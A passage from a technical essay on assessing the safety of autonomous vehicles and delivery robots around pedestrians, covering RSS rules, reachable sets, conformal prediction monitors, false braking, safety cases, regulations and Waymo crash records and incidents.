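For pedestrians, the rules also depend on who has priority. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority, and someone standing still could set off in any direction. If that person has a delay of 0.5 s and accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s², the car must be able to stay out of a circle of 0.5 m radius around them. For someone running at 10 km/h, the paper gives a distance of 15 m, but the same parameters give about 5 m. On a road where cars have priority, the car may assume that people on the pavement will stay there.

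That last assumption matters a great deal. Suppose the car has priority and the pedestrian steps off the kerb when it is 10 m away. Because this is less than 14.4 m, the car isn't responsible under RSS for what follows, though it still has to brake. After 0.5 s it has 6 m left. It then brakes at 4 m/s² and hits the pedestrian at 4 m/s, having followed the rules throughout. RSS defines who is to blame for a collision, so an assessor who wants to know how many people a vehicle will hit needs an additional measure.

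IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, addresses the same problem without requiring a particular formula. It lists the aspects of other road users' movement, such as speed, acceleration and braking, for which a safety model has to assume reasonable limits in common scenarios, but it does not set the limits. Two developers can therefore both follow the standard while one assumes that pedestrians walk and the other that they may run, so an assessor has to ask which values each developer used.

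Another weakness of fixed rules is that they flag a lot of ordinary driving. When Luo and colleagues used a safe-distance rule to pick out simulated crashes, it did little better than guessing. The rule could still serve as a monitor, which has to leave room to stop before anyone knows how the encounter will end, but the result suggests that many of its interventions would turn out to be unnecessary.

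### Every position a person could reach

A reachable set contains every position someone could get to within stated limits on speed and acceleration. If a pedestrian can move at up to $v_{\max}$ in any direction, the set after $t$ seconds is a circle of radius $v_{\max}t$ around their current position. If the limit is on acceleration instead, the circle is centred on the constant-velocity prediction and has a radius of $\tfrac12 a_{\max}t^2$, until the person reaches top speed.

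The set covers every movement people can make within the assumed limits, so the monitor doesn't need a forecast. However, the set's area grows quickly, with the square of the time. The table shows this growth for 12 people standing at random places in a 10 m square hall, each able to walk at 1.6 m/s.

| Time ahead | Radius | Area per person | Share of the floor someone could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
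| 0.4 s | 0.64 m | 1.3 m² | About 14% |
| 1 s | 1.6 m | 8.0 m² | About 57% |
| 2 s | 3.2 m | 32 m² | About 94% |

A robot that requires a clear path for the next two seconds will rarely find one in this hall. This is the freezing robot problem again, and a better forecast can't help because the method doesn't use forecasts.

A monitor that looks less far ahead can treat more of the floor as free. The robot in the speed-and-separation example needs 0.4 s to react and stop from 1.0 m/s. As long as a stopped robot is harmless, its monitor only has to check that nobody can reach it before it has stopped, which leaves most of the floor free.

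The same method works less well for cars. Suppose someone on the pavement is standing 1 m from the car's path and could run at 3 m/s. They could be in front of the car in 0.33 s, which is less than its reaction time, so the car could not drive past them at any speed. Anyone who uses reachable sets on an ordinary street has to shrink them by assuming that people usually stay on the pavement, which makes the method a version of RSS.

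### A radius from past forecast errors

Conformal prediction sets the size of the region using the errors of earlier forecasts. Suppose an assessor has 99 independent past cases in which a program forecast a pedestrian's position one second ahead. The assessor measures the distance between the forecast and actual positions in each case, then uses the 95th smallest distance as the region's radius.

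If a new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The error falls within the radius if it takes one of the first 95 places, so the probability is 95%. The argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their probabilities. It doesn't require a normal distribution or a good predictor, though a bad predictor results in a larger radius.

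The 95% is an average over all the sets of 99 cases the assessor might have collected. For a particular set, the true coverage is usually between 90% and 98%.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over people, so it can be worthless at a kerb. Suppose the program forecast that all 99 pedestrians would wait, but only 96 did and three walked out into the road. The 95th smallest error belongs to somebody who waited, so the radius might be 10 cm. A monitor using that radius would let the car drive past everyone at full speed. It would miss everyone who stepped out, even though the coverage was at least as high as promised.

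An assessor can ask for 99% coverage, which here means setting the radius to the largest of the 99 errors. That radius would cover people who walk out, but the car would then slow for everybody. Slowing for only some people requires a better predictor, so conformal prediction complements a learned forecast but can't replace it.

A path also has more than one time step. If each of ten steps has 95% coverage, the person could be outside the region at some point in up to half of cases. One common fix is to require 99.5% coverage at each step, which guarantees 95% for the whole path but needs at least 199 past cases. The other is to scale down the errors at later steps, which are naturally larger, and then record only the worst error along each past path. Using the 95th smallest of the 99 worst errors as the bound then gives 95% coverage for the whole path.

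*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) combines the forecast errors for everyone in view by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, and uses the result as the radius of a circle around each person. The robot therefore has less room in a crowd, even when the individual forecasts are no worse. For example, if 12 forecasts are each 0.3 m off, every pedestrian gets a circle with a radius of at least 1.04 m.

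### When the monitor changes how people move

Adding the radius changes the robot's behavior, which changes how people respond. Suppose the 99 cases come from a robot that passed close to people, who stepped aside predictably. With the radius added, the robot slows down early, so some people walk in front of it and others stop to see what it will do. The errors from the 99 cases no longer apply to these people.

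*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem, because new behaviour requires a new radius, which changes the behaviour again. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) makes the same point about the usual procedure, in which developers collect the errors using a controller without a safety margin and then add one.

Collecting new cases after each change does not solve the problem by itself, because the radius computed from them changes the behaviour again. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares several ways to handle this. Some methods change the controller in steps and enlarge the radius by the most that the errors could have shifted between steps. This preserves the guarantee, but someone has to supply a bound on that shift, which for pedestrians means a limit on how strongly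 they react to a robot. Other methods repeat the cycle until the radius converges, which happens only under certain mathematical conditions, and they give no guarantee for the rounds before convergence.

Adaptive methods give up on a fixed radius and correct it during operation:

$$q_{\text{new}} = q + \gamma\,(m - \alpha)$$

Here $q$ is the radius, $\alpha$ is the share of misses the designer will accept, $\gamma$ sets how fast the radius is corrected, and $m$ is 1 if the person ended up outside the radius and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$ m, each miss adds 9 cm to the radius and each success subtracts 1 cm. The radius stays level only if there is one miss for every nine successes, so the long-run coverage is 90% however people behave.

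The weakness of a long-run guarantee is that it allows errors to cluster. At ten updates a second, a robot makes 6,000 predictions in ten minutes and may get 600 of them wrong. It could be right for nine minutes in an empty corridor and wrong for one minute in a crowd.

### Experiments in simulated crowds

Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, trained a robot to keep out of adaptive regions around 20 simulated people, with a target coverage of 90%. They compared circular regions with ellipses that stretch in the direction where the forecasts are usually wrong. They then tested the robot with crowds that behaved differently from those in training. In one test, a stream of people crossed its route at about 1.8 m/s, compared with around 1 m/s in training.

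Ten seconds into that test, the circles for the next step contained only 52% of the true positions and the ellipses 74%. In a test with merging streams, the ellipses dropped to 68%. Li, Guo and Li point out that they cap the size of the regions, which removes the guarantee. The cap can't fully explain the low coverage, because the circles averaged 1.07 m² at ten seconds and the cap allows 3.14 m². The circles were also growing too slowly. By 20 seconds they had reached 2.06 m² and coverage was back to 91%, but the average run had already ended.

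Collisions followed the same pattern. With the familiar crowd, the robot using ellipses collided in 2.2% of runs, and with the crossing stream in 21.4%. The version with circles collided in 25.5%, so the shape of the region does help somewhat. Still, a robot that hits someone in a fifth of its runs isn't safe, whatever its long-run coverage. (There was no separate monitor in this experiment. The regions only influenced what the planner learned.)

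Guo and colleagues built a full monitor. Their planner avoids the conformal circles where possible, and a separate check then tests the whole path against them. If the path fails, the monitor tries a small library of slower, turning and stopping manoeuvres, and brakes if none of those passes. In simulation with 4 to 12 pedestrians, the robot reached its goal in 83 of 90 runs and collided in two. Another planner treated adaptive circles as absolute barriers, and the oversized regions slowed its robot down. With eight people walking towards it, that robot took over 100 s and never arrived within the time limit, while Guo and colleagues' robot took 39 s.

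These results are encouraging, but we can learn little from them about the monitor itself. Switching it off reduced the average closest distance from 0.56 to 0.52 m and saved about two seconds. If those averages come from ten runs each, like the main results, the 4 cm difference could easily be due to chance. Guo and colleagues also ran the system on a four-legged robot but reported no collision or success rates for it.

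Their mathematical guarantee is also weaker than it looks. It limits how often the robot gets closer than the required clearance, but that limit is the sum of the accepted miss rate, the share of steps in which no manoeuvre passed the check, the share in which the robot failed to track a pedestrian, and a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. The last term shrinks very slowly. With its tuning constant set to 1, it is still 23 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 11 after a million. The guarantee is useful evidence that the method eventually corrects itself, but an assessor can learn almost nothing from it about a single trip along a pavement.

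### What needless braking costs

A monitor makes so many checks that even a tiny error rate can cause repeated false alarms. At ten checks a second, it makes 288,000 in an eight-hour day. If one check in 100,000 wrongly fails, the vehicle brakes unnecessarily about three times a day. Requiring two failed checks in a row would remove most isolated errors but delay braking by 0.1 s, during which a car at 8 m/s travels 0.8 m.

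There is some evidence that hard braking injures people inside the car. In 2026, TechCrunch used data from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, to report on injuries to people who test robotaxis for Waymo and Zoox. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* summarises that report and mentions sprains, back pain and whiplash. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* counts at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025. According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, 11 of the 2025 injuries were to Waymo testers employed by the contractor Transdev, mostly from aggressive braking. One of them, in Phoenix, was off work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason.

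SlashGear also describes a Waymo car that braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver needed 175 days off work. That stop responded to a real hazard and may well have been right. But Zoox testers told TechCrunch that in July 2026 their cars were still braking too hard when the software detected something that wasn't there.

These figures can't be turned into an injury rate, because none of the accounts gives the distance driven, and Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* notes that narrow reporting rules leave the OSHA data incomplete. The accounts also don't distinguish braking by a planner from braking by a separate monitor. They do show that a sudden stop can injure someone without a collision, so a developer can't assume that stopping is always safe.

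Hard braking can also endanger people behind the car. In May 2024, US regulators opened an investigation into Zoox after two motorcycles ran into the back of its cars, which had braked suddenly (The Washington Times, 2024). Suppose a robotaxi and the car behind it are both travelling at 8 m/s, and the driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The driver needs a gap of 9.3 m to avoid a collision if the robotaxi brakes at 8 m/s², but only 5.3 m if it brakes at 4 m/s².

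Triggering the brakes earlier allows softer braking but produces more false alarms, because the information is less certain. A sensible compromise is to brake gently at the first failed check and brake hard only if the danger persists. An assessor should then ask how many times per hour of driving the system brakes gently and how many times it brakes hard.

### People whom neither component detects

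All three methods draw a region around a person the vehicle has already detected. If the monitor takes its list of people from the planner's own perception software and that list omits a child, neither the planner nor the monitor will account for the child. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a shared failure in sensing, modelling or timing can defeat both the check and the fallback.

A monitor that shares the planner's perception can't catch decisions that are dangerous because the planner failed to detect somebody, and improving the monitor's formula or radius doesn't change this. Suppose a planner makes 100 dangerous decisions, half of them for this reason. A monitor that catches 99% of the rest misses 50.5 in total, and one that catches 99.9% still misses 50.05.

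Conformal prediction can't detect the problem either, because a person who never appears in the tracks adds no forecast error to the 99. Guo and colleagues account for missed pedestrians with a separate term in their limit, but somebody still has to find out how large that term is.

The usual remedy is a second source of information. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent systems able to detect any object. For a monitor, the second system can be crude. A laser scanner can report anything solid within the stopping distance without recognising whether it is a child. But it will also report plastic bags and clouds of steam, which brings back the false alarms.

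Even an independent monitor cannot detect a child behind a parked van that blocks every sensor on the car, so it has to assume that somebody might be there. Assuming the worst about every hidden spot would stop traffic, so developers again have to choose a reasonable limit, such as assuming that a child might walk out but not sprint. The monitor's main option is to make the car pass the van more slowly.

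An assessor can test whether the planner and monitor share blind spots by taking recorded scenes in which the vehicle has to stop for someone, deleting that person from the planner's list of detections, and running both systems again. If the monitor has its own working sensor, it should still stop the vehicle. If it never does, it protects people from the planner's bad decisions but not from missed detections, and the developer shouldn't count it as a second layer of defence against them.

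## Using the measures in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, uses one to judge whether each new configuration is ready for the road, and uses its crash statistics as a check afterwards. Indicators, tests, monitors and crash records can each serve as evidence for a different part of the argument.

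### One claim and its weakest link

Suppose a developer claims that *at crossings without signals in this district, in daylight and dry weather, software version 12 hits pedestrians no more often than human drivers do.* The claim is specific about the place, conditions, software version and comparison, so evidence can contradict it. The figures below are invented.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Main doubt |
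|---|---|---|
| The vehicle leaves people room | A roadside sensor recorded 3,000 encounters. 0.4% required braking above 4 m/s², against 1.1% of 3,000 with human drivers | Other crossings may differ |
| Fewer such encounters mean fewer collisions | Comparisons of conflicts and crashes among human drivers | Nobody has tested this for the planner |
| The vehicle detects everyone | Its log contains all 3,000 pedestrians the roadside sensor saw | It could still miss up to 0.1% |
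| It copes with rare events | Closed-loop tests with children stepping out from behind vans | The children are simulated |
| The crash record agrees | No pedestrian injuries in 2 million miles | Too few miles |

The last row adds very little to the safety case. Waymo's own comparison uses a human rate of about 0.34 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would also drive 2 million miles without such a crash about half the time.

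The second row has the weakest support. Evidence that pedestrian conflicts predict pedestrian crashes is limited even for human drivers, and a planner may fail in ways that produce no close encounters beforehand. Recording another 100,000 encounters would make the first row more precise but would not strengthen the second. Running several versions of the planner through closed-loop tests would be more useful, because it would show whether the versions with more conflicts also have more collisions.

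The third row is also weaker than it looks. If a fleet has 10,000 such encounters a day, a 0.1% miss rate means it fails to detect ten pedestrians a day.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires developers to keep checking the safety case after deployment. They do this with safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measurement attached to a particular claim, with a threshold beyond which the claim no longer holds.

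"No more than 0.5% of crossing encounters require braking above 4 m/s²" is a safety performance indicator (SPI). If the share rises to 0.8%, part of the safety case is false even though nobody has been hurt, and the developer has to fix the vehicle or revise the argument. A fleet's average time to collision (TTC) isn't an SPI by itself, because no value of it would contradict a claim in the safety case.

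An SPI can also test an assumption. If the developer ran the closed-loop tests assuming that 10% of people at the kerb step out, and fleet data show that 20% do, the test results no longer apply to this district. UL 4600 lets the developer choose the indicators and thresholds, so an assessor should check that the developer chose them before seeing the results.

### What regulators ask for

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, includes a threshold based on TTC. When another vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if TTC at that moment is greater than

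$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed in m/s. This is the stopping formula from the discussion of thresholds, with a reaction time of 0.35 s and braking of 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 8 m/s it gives 1.02 s. The regulation's guidance also describes a competent, careful human driver, who takes 0.4 s to recognise a risk and another 0.75 s to start braking.

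The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to report safety-relevant occurrences in service. It gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles, less than half the US rate for human drivers.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone.

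US federal rules concentrate on reporting crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) explain that companies must report crashes in which the automation was engaged within 30 seconds of impact. Since June 2025, the minimum damage for a report has been closer to the level at which human drivers must call the police. Companies don't have to report how many miles they drive, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for most of them. Nor do they have to report encounters that end without a crash, however close.

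### Santa Monica and the attentive driver

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car struck and slightly injured a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the crash in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and ran between it and the large SUV in front, into the path of the Waymo coming from the other direction.

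The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of Waymo's federal filing, lists the speed as 6 mph.

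A model like this puts an imaginary driver into a reconstruction of the scene. It estimates when the driver could first have noticed the danger, adds a response time, and then simulates braking until the car stops or hits someone. Waymo calls its reference driver NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", and presumably used it to produce the 14 mph figure. Nobody knows how many miles real people drive in that state, so Waymo uses the model to judge responses to particular events, not to calculate crash rates.

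Waymo's advantage depends heavily on the human's modelled response time, as a rough calculation shows. If both drivers brake at 8 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.2 m and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.2 m. A car at 17 mph covers the 2 m difference in about a quarter of a second, so Waymo's advantage comes from braking about that much sooner. Changing the human's modelled response time by 0.1 s would change the human's final speed from 14 mph to 12 or 16 mph. An assessor therefore needs to know the response time Waymo used and how uncertain it is.

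The starting speed matters just as much. If the car took 0.3 s to react, the girl appeared 5.4 m ahead and the attentive driver would have taken 0.56 s. In the table, the distance stays at 5.4 m and only the starting speed changes.

| Starting speed | Impact speed, automated car | Impact speed, attentive driver |
|---|---|---|
| 13 mph | Stops | Just stops |
| 15 mph | Stops | 10 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
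| 20 mph | 13 mph | 19 mph |
| 25 mph | 21 mph | 25 mph (no time to brake) |

An extra 3 mph at the start would have eliminated nearly all of the automated car's advantage. If the car had started 2 mph slower, it would have stopped about 0.6 m short. This is a rough estimate, not a reconstruction, because a slower car would also have reached the girl at a different moment.

The crash happened in a 25 mph zone, but only about 40 feet (12 m) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, according to the NTSB. The car was going 17 mph, which was within the posted limit. A model that also starts the human driver at 17 mph can't be used to judge whether a careful driver would have been going that fast past a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time.

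That question is central to the federal investigation. *ODI Resume* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, says investigators will examine whether the car showed appropriate caution so close to a school, how it follows speed limits there, and what it did after the impact. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, William Riggs of the University of San Francisco says that Waymo's cars keep to the limit, unlike many people driving through school zones, and that a faster car would have hit the girl much harder. He is probably right about typical drivers, but the investigators' test of appropriate caution is stricter than a comparison with those drivers.

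The NTSB's preliminary account, from March 2026, gives no probable cause, but it establishes the speed limits, the queue of cars and the point of contact, near the front-right headlight. The girl came from the car's left, so contact there means she had crossed most of its path. The public copy of Waymo's reply to NHTSA omits the answers, so outsiders can't use it to check the 14 mph figure.

### A disputed near miss in San Francisco

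*Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a two-year-old girl fell while crossing Sanchez Street with her father, Ben Fisher, in late August 2026. A Waymo car that had been waiting at a stop sign had begun to move. Fisher ran forward with the child's stroller to block it, and the car stopped about 13 feet (4 m) away. He believes he saved her life, but Waymo says the car had stopped before he pushed the stroller in front of it.

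In Santa Monica, investigators could establish the speed of the impact. Here the only measurement is the final distance, which fits both accounts. If the car crept forward at 1 m/s and stopped gently before Fisher moved, its lowest TTC to the child would have been over 4 s. If it was instead doing 4 m/s and braked at 4 m/s² only when the stroller appeared, it would have started braking 6 m away, at a TTC of 1.5 s. In both cases it ends up 4 m from her.

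These data would settle most of the dispute:

- Video from the car, and preferably from another camera, synchronised to show when the girl fell, when the car began to brake and when the stroller moved.
- The car's speed and acceleration throughout.
- The tracked positions of the girl and her father, including whether the software kept detecting her once she was on the ground.
- The path the planner intended to follow just before Fisher stepped in. If it already ended short of the girl, she was probably safe. If it continued through the crosswalk, he may well have prevented a collision.
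- A rerun of the same software with Fisher deleted from the scene, after a check that it reproduces what the car actually did.
- The two points between which someone measured the 13 feet.

NHTSA requested much of this for the Santa Monica crash. In questions reproduced in Waymo's reply, it asked for video synchronised with the car's planned paths, the predicted trajectories of other road users, and everyone's speed. The crash-reporting order would not require Waymo to hand over the same records for the San Francisco incident, because there was no crash.

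### What the crash records show so far

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo counts seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, where it would expect 93 from human drivers over the same distance, a reduction of 93%. If the expected 93 crashes were exact, chance variation in the seven would put the reduction between 85% and 97%.

Teoh and colleagues had much less driving data, about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. They found one pedestrian crash serious enough to report to the police. The resulting rate is 76% below the human rate, but the 95% interval runs from 97% below to 69% above.

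| | Waymo | Insurance Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crashes | 93% fewer (injury only) | 76% fewer (police-reportable) |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 95% fewer | No separate comparison |
| All police-reportable crashes | Not among its main results | 68% fewer |

The 95% and 68% figures differ mostly because they cover different crashes. The institute's 68% includes crashes that only dented a bumper, and Waymo's advantage is larger for crashes that injure people.

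The two sources almost agree on injury crashes, but they adjust the data differently. Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues instead remove minor incidents from the automated vehicles' record. They read descriptions of 736 incidents, from Waymo and other companies, and judged that a reasonable person would not have reported 78% of them.

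The human benchmarks agree less well. Without its adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's benchmark for Phoenix is 1.33 injury crashes per million miles, the same as the institute's, and the two figures for Los Angeles are nearly equal. But for San Francisco, Waymo's unadjusted benchmark is 4.6, while the institute's is 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, while the institute averages over the whole urban area.

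The institute's human rate for pedestrian crashes is 0.08 per million miles, about a quarter of Waymo's human benchmark. At the institute's rate, human drivers would have about 23 pedestrian crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's seven would then be a reduction of 69%, with an interval from roughly 37% to 88%. This comparison probably understates Waymo's reduction, because a car passes more pedestrians in a mile downtown than in a mile in the suburbs. The reduction therefore seems real, but its size depends heavily on the benchmark.

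Empty cars also lower Waymo's general injury figures, since nearly half of its vehicles in the institute's police-reportable crashes had nobody inside, but this can't explain the pedestrian figures.

Raw crash counts are a poor guide to safety because they leave out fleet size and the circumstances of each crash. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, but the company also put more cars on the road. The Waymo was standing still in 82 of the 186 crashes reported so far in 2026.

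Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. It has driven close to the 275 million miles that would be enough if nobody had died, but the Los Angeles Times lists three fatal crashes involving its cars, including one that killed a pedestrian in Dallas in August 2026. Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of them.

### Conflicts with a shuttle at one Italian crosswalk

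Crash records don't show how a vehicle behaves around the pedestrians it doesn't hit. For *Comparative Conflict Analysis between Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles with Pedestrians*, Avignone, Bassani and colleagues (2026) filmed everyday encounters at a crosswalk without signals near an Italian hospital, for 24 hours spread over eight days. They compared 33 pedestrian encounters with an automated shuttle to 135 with human drivers.

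| | Shuttle | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Average minimum TTC | 3.66 s | 2.89 s |
| Lowest minimum TTC | Above 1.5 s | 0.33 s |
| Vehicle yielded | 100% | 80% |
| Pedestrian stopped for over 1 s | 12% | 24% |

Avignone and colleagues conclude that the shuttle was safer, but they found no significant difference between the two sets of TTC values (p = 0.415). None of the 33 encounters had a TTC below 1.5 s, but with so small a sample the true share could still be as high as about 9%. The difference in yielding is stronger evidence, because a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the shuttle and the human drivers were equally likely to yield.

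The result may not apply to other automated vehicles. This shuttle waited until the crosswalk was completely clear, which a robotaxi designed to keep moving might not do. Avignone and colleagues also treated each pedestrian as a point and averaged positions over one second, which smooths out sudden stops. The study is most useful as a template for a safety case, because the same camera measured both kinds of vehicle at the same place.

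### Evidence after a software update

Retraining a planner can change its behaviour in every scene, including ones the developer wasn't trying to improve, so safety evidence for one version doesn't automatically apply to the next.

| Evidence | What to do with it after retraining |
|---|---|
| Crash record | Treat it as background, since it describes earlier versions |
| Recordings of pedestrians, and local thresholds | Keep them, but check whether people respond differently to the new version |
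| Test scenes | Keep the scenes and rerun them all, with some new ones |
| Link between conflicts and crashes | Check any ratio measured on the old planner |
| Tests of a separate monitor | Keep the sensor and braking tests if the monitor is unchanged; measure forecast errors and false alarms again |

Waymo pools the crashes from all its software releases because each release alone would have too few for a comparison. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the effect of the service as a whole, but it can't show that the latest release is as good as the average one. Waymo relies on testing each release to show that.

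Waymo's trouble with school buses shows what pooled injury figures can miss. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights but sometimes set off again before the lights went off. In one case a student was still in the road. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* dates the affected software to a release on 20 August 2025. Waymo told NPR that nobody had been injured (*Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*), so the fault did not affect its injury rate. A safety performance indicator (SPI) that counted early departures from school buses would have registered the first one.

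Waymo said it had finished installing the fix in November 2025. The NTSB is investigating further incidents on 12 and 14 January 2026, and Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations came after the fix. NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. A safety case should treat the effectiveness of a fix as a claim that needs evidence, and the developer should restart the count of violations on the day of the update.

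Indicators are valuable at this point because they accumulate much faster than crashes. Waymo's record works out to one pedestrian injury crash per 39 million miles. To rule out that an update has doubled that rate, the developer would have to drive the new version about 58 million miles without such a crash. If the old version had one conflict with a pedestrian every 10,000 miles, a new version with the same rate would have about ten in its first 100,000 miles. If it has 20, the developer should stop the rollout, since chance alone would produce 20 or more in fewer than one in 200 updates.

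A normal conflict count doesn't show that the update is safe. If retraining has made the planner worse at detecting people in wheelchairs, the count may hardly change until the car hits someone in a wheelchair, so the developer also needs a safety performance indicator (SPI) for missed detections, checked against a separate sensor. A high count can also be a false alarm, for example if the new version drives on busier streets, so the assessor should count conflicts per encounter as well as per mile. The developer should install the update on a few cars first and decide beforehand what count would require going back to the old version.
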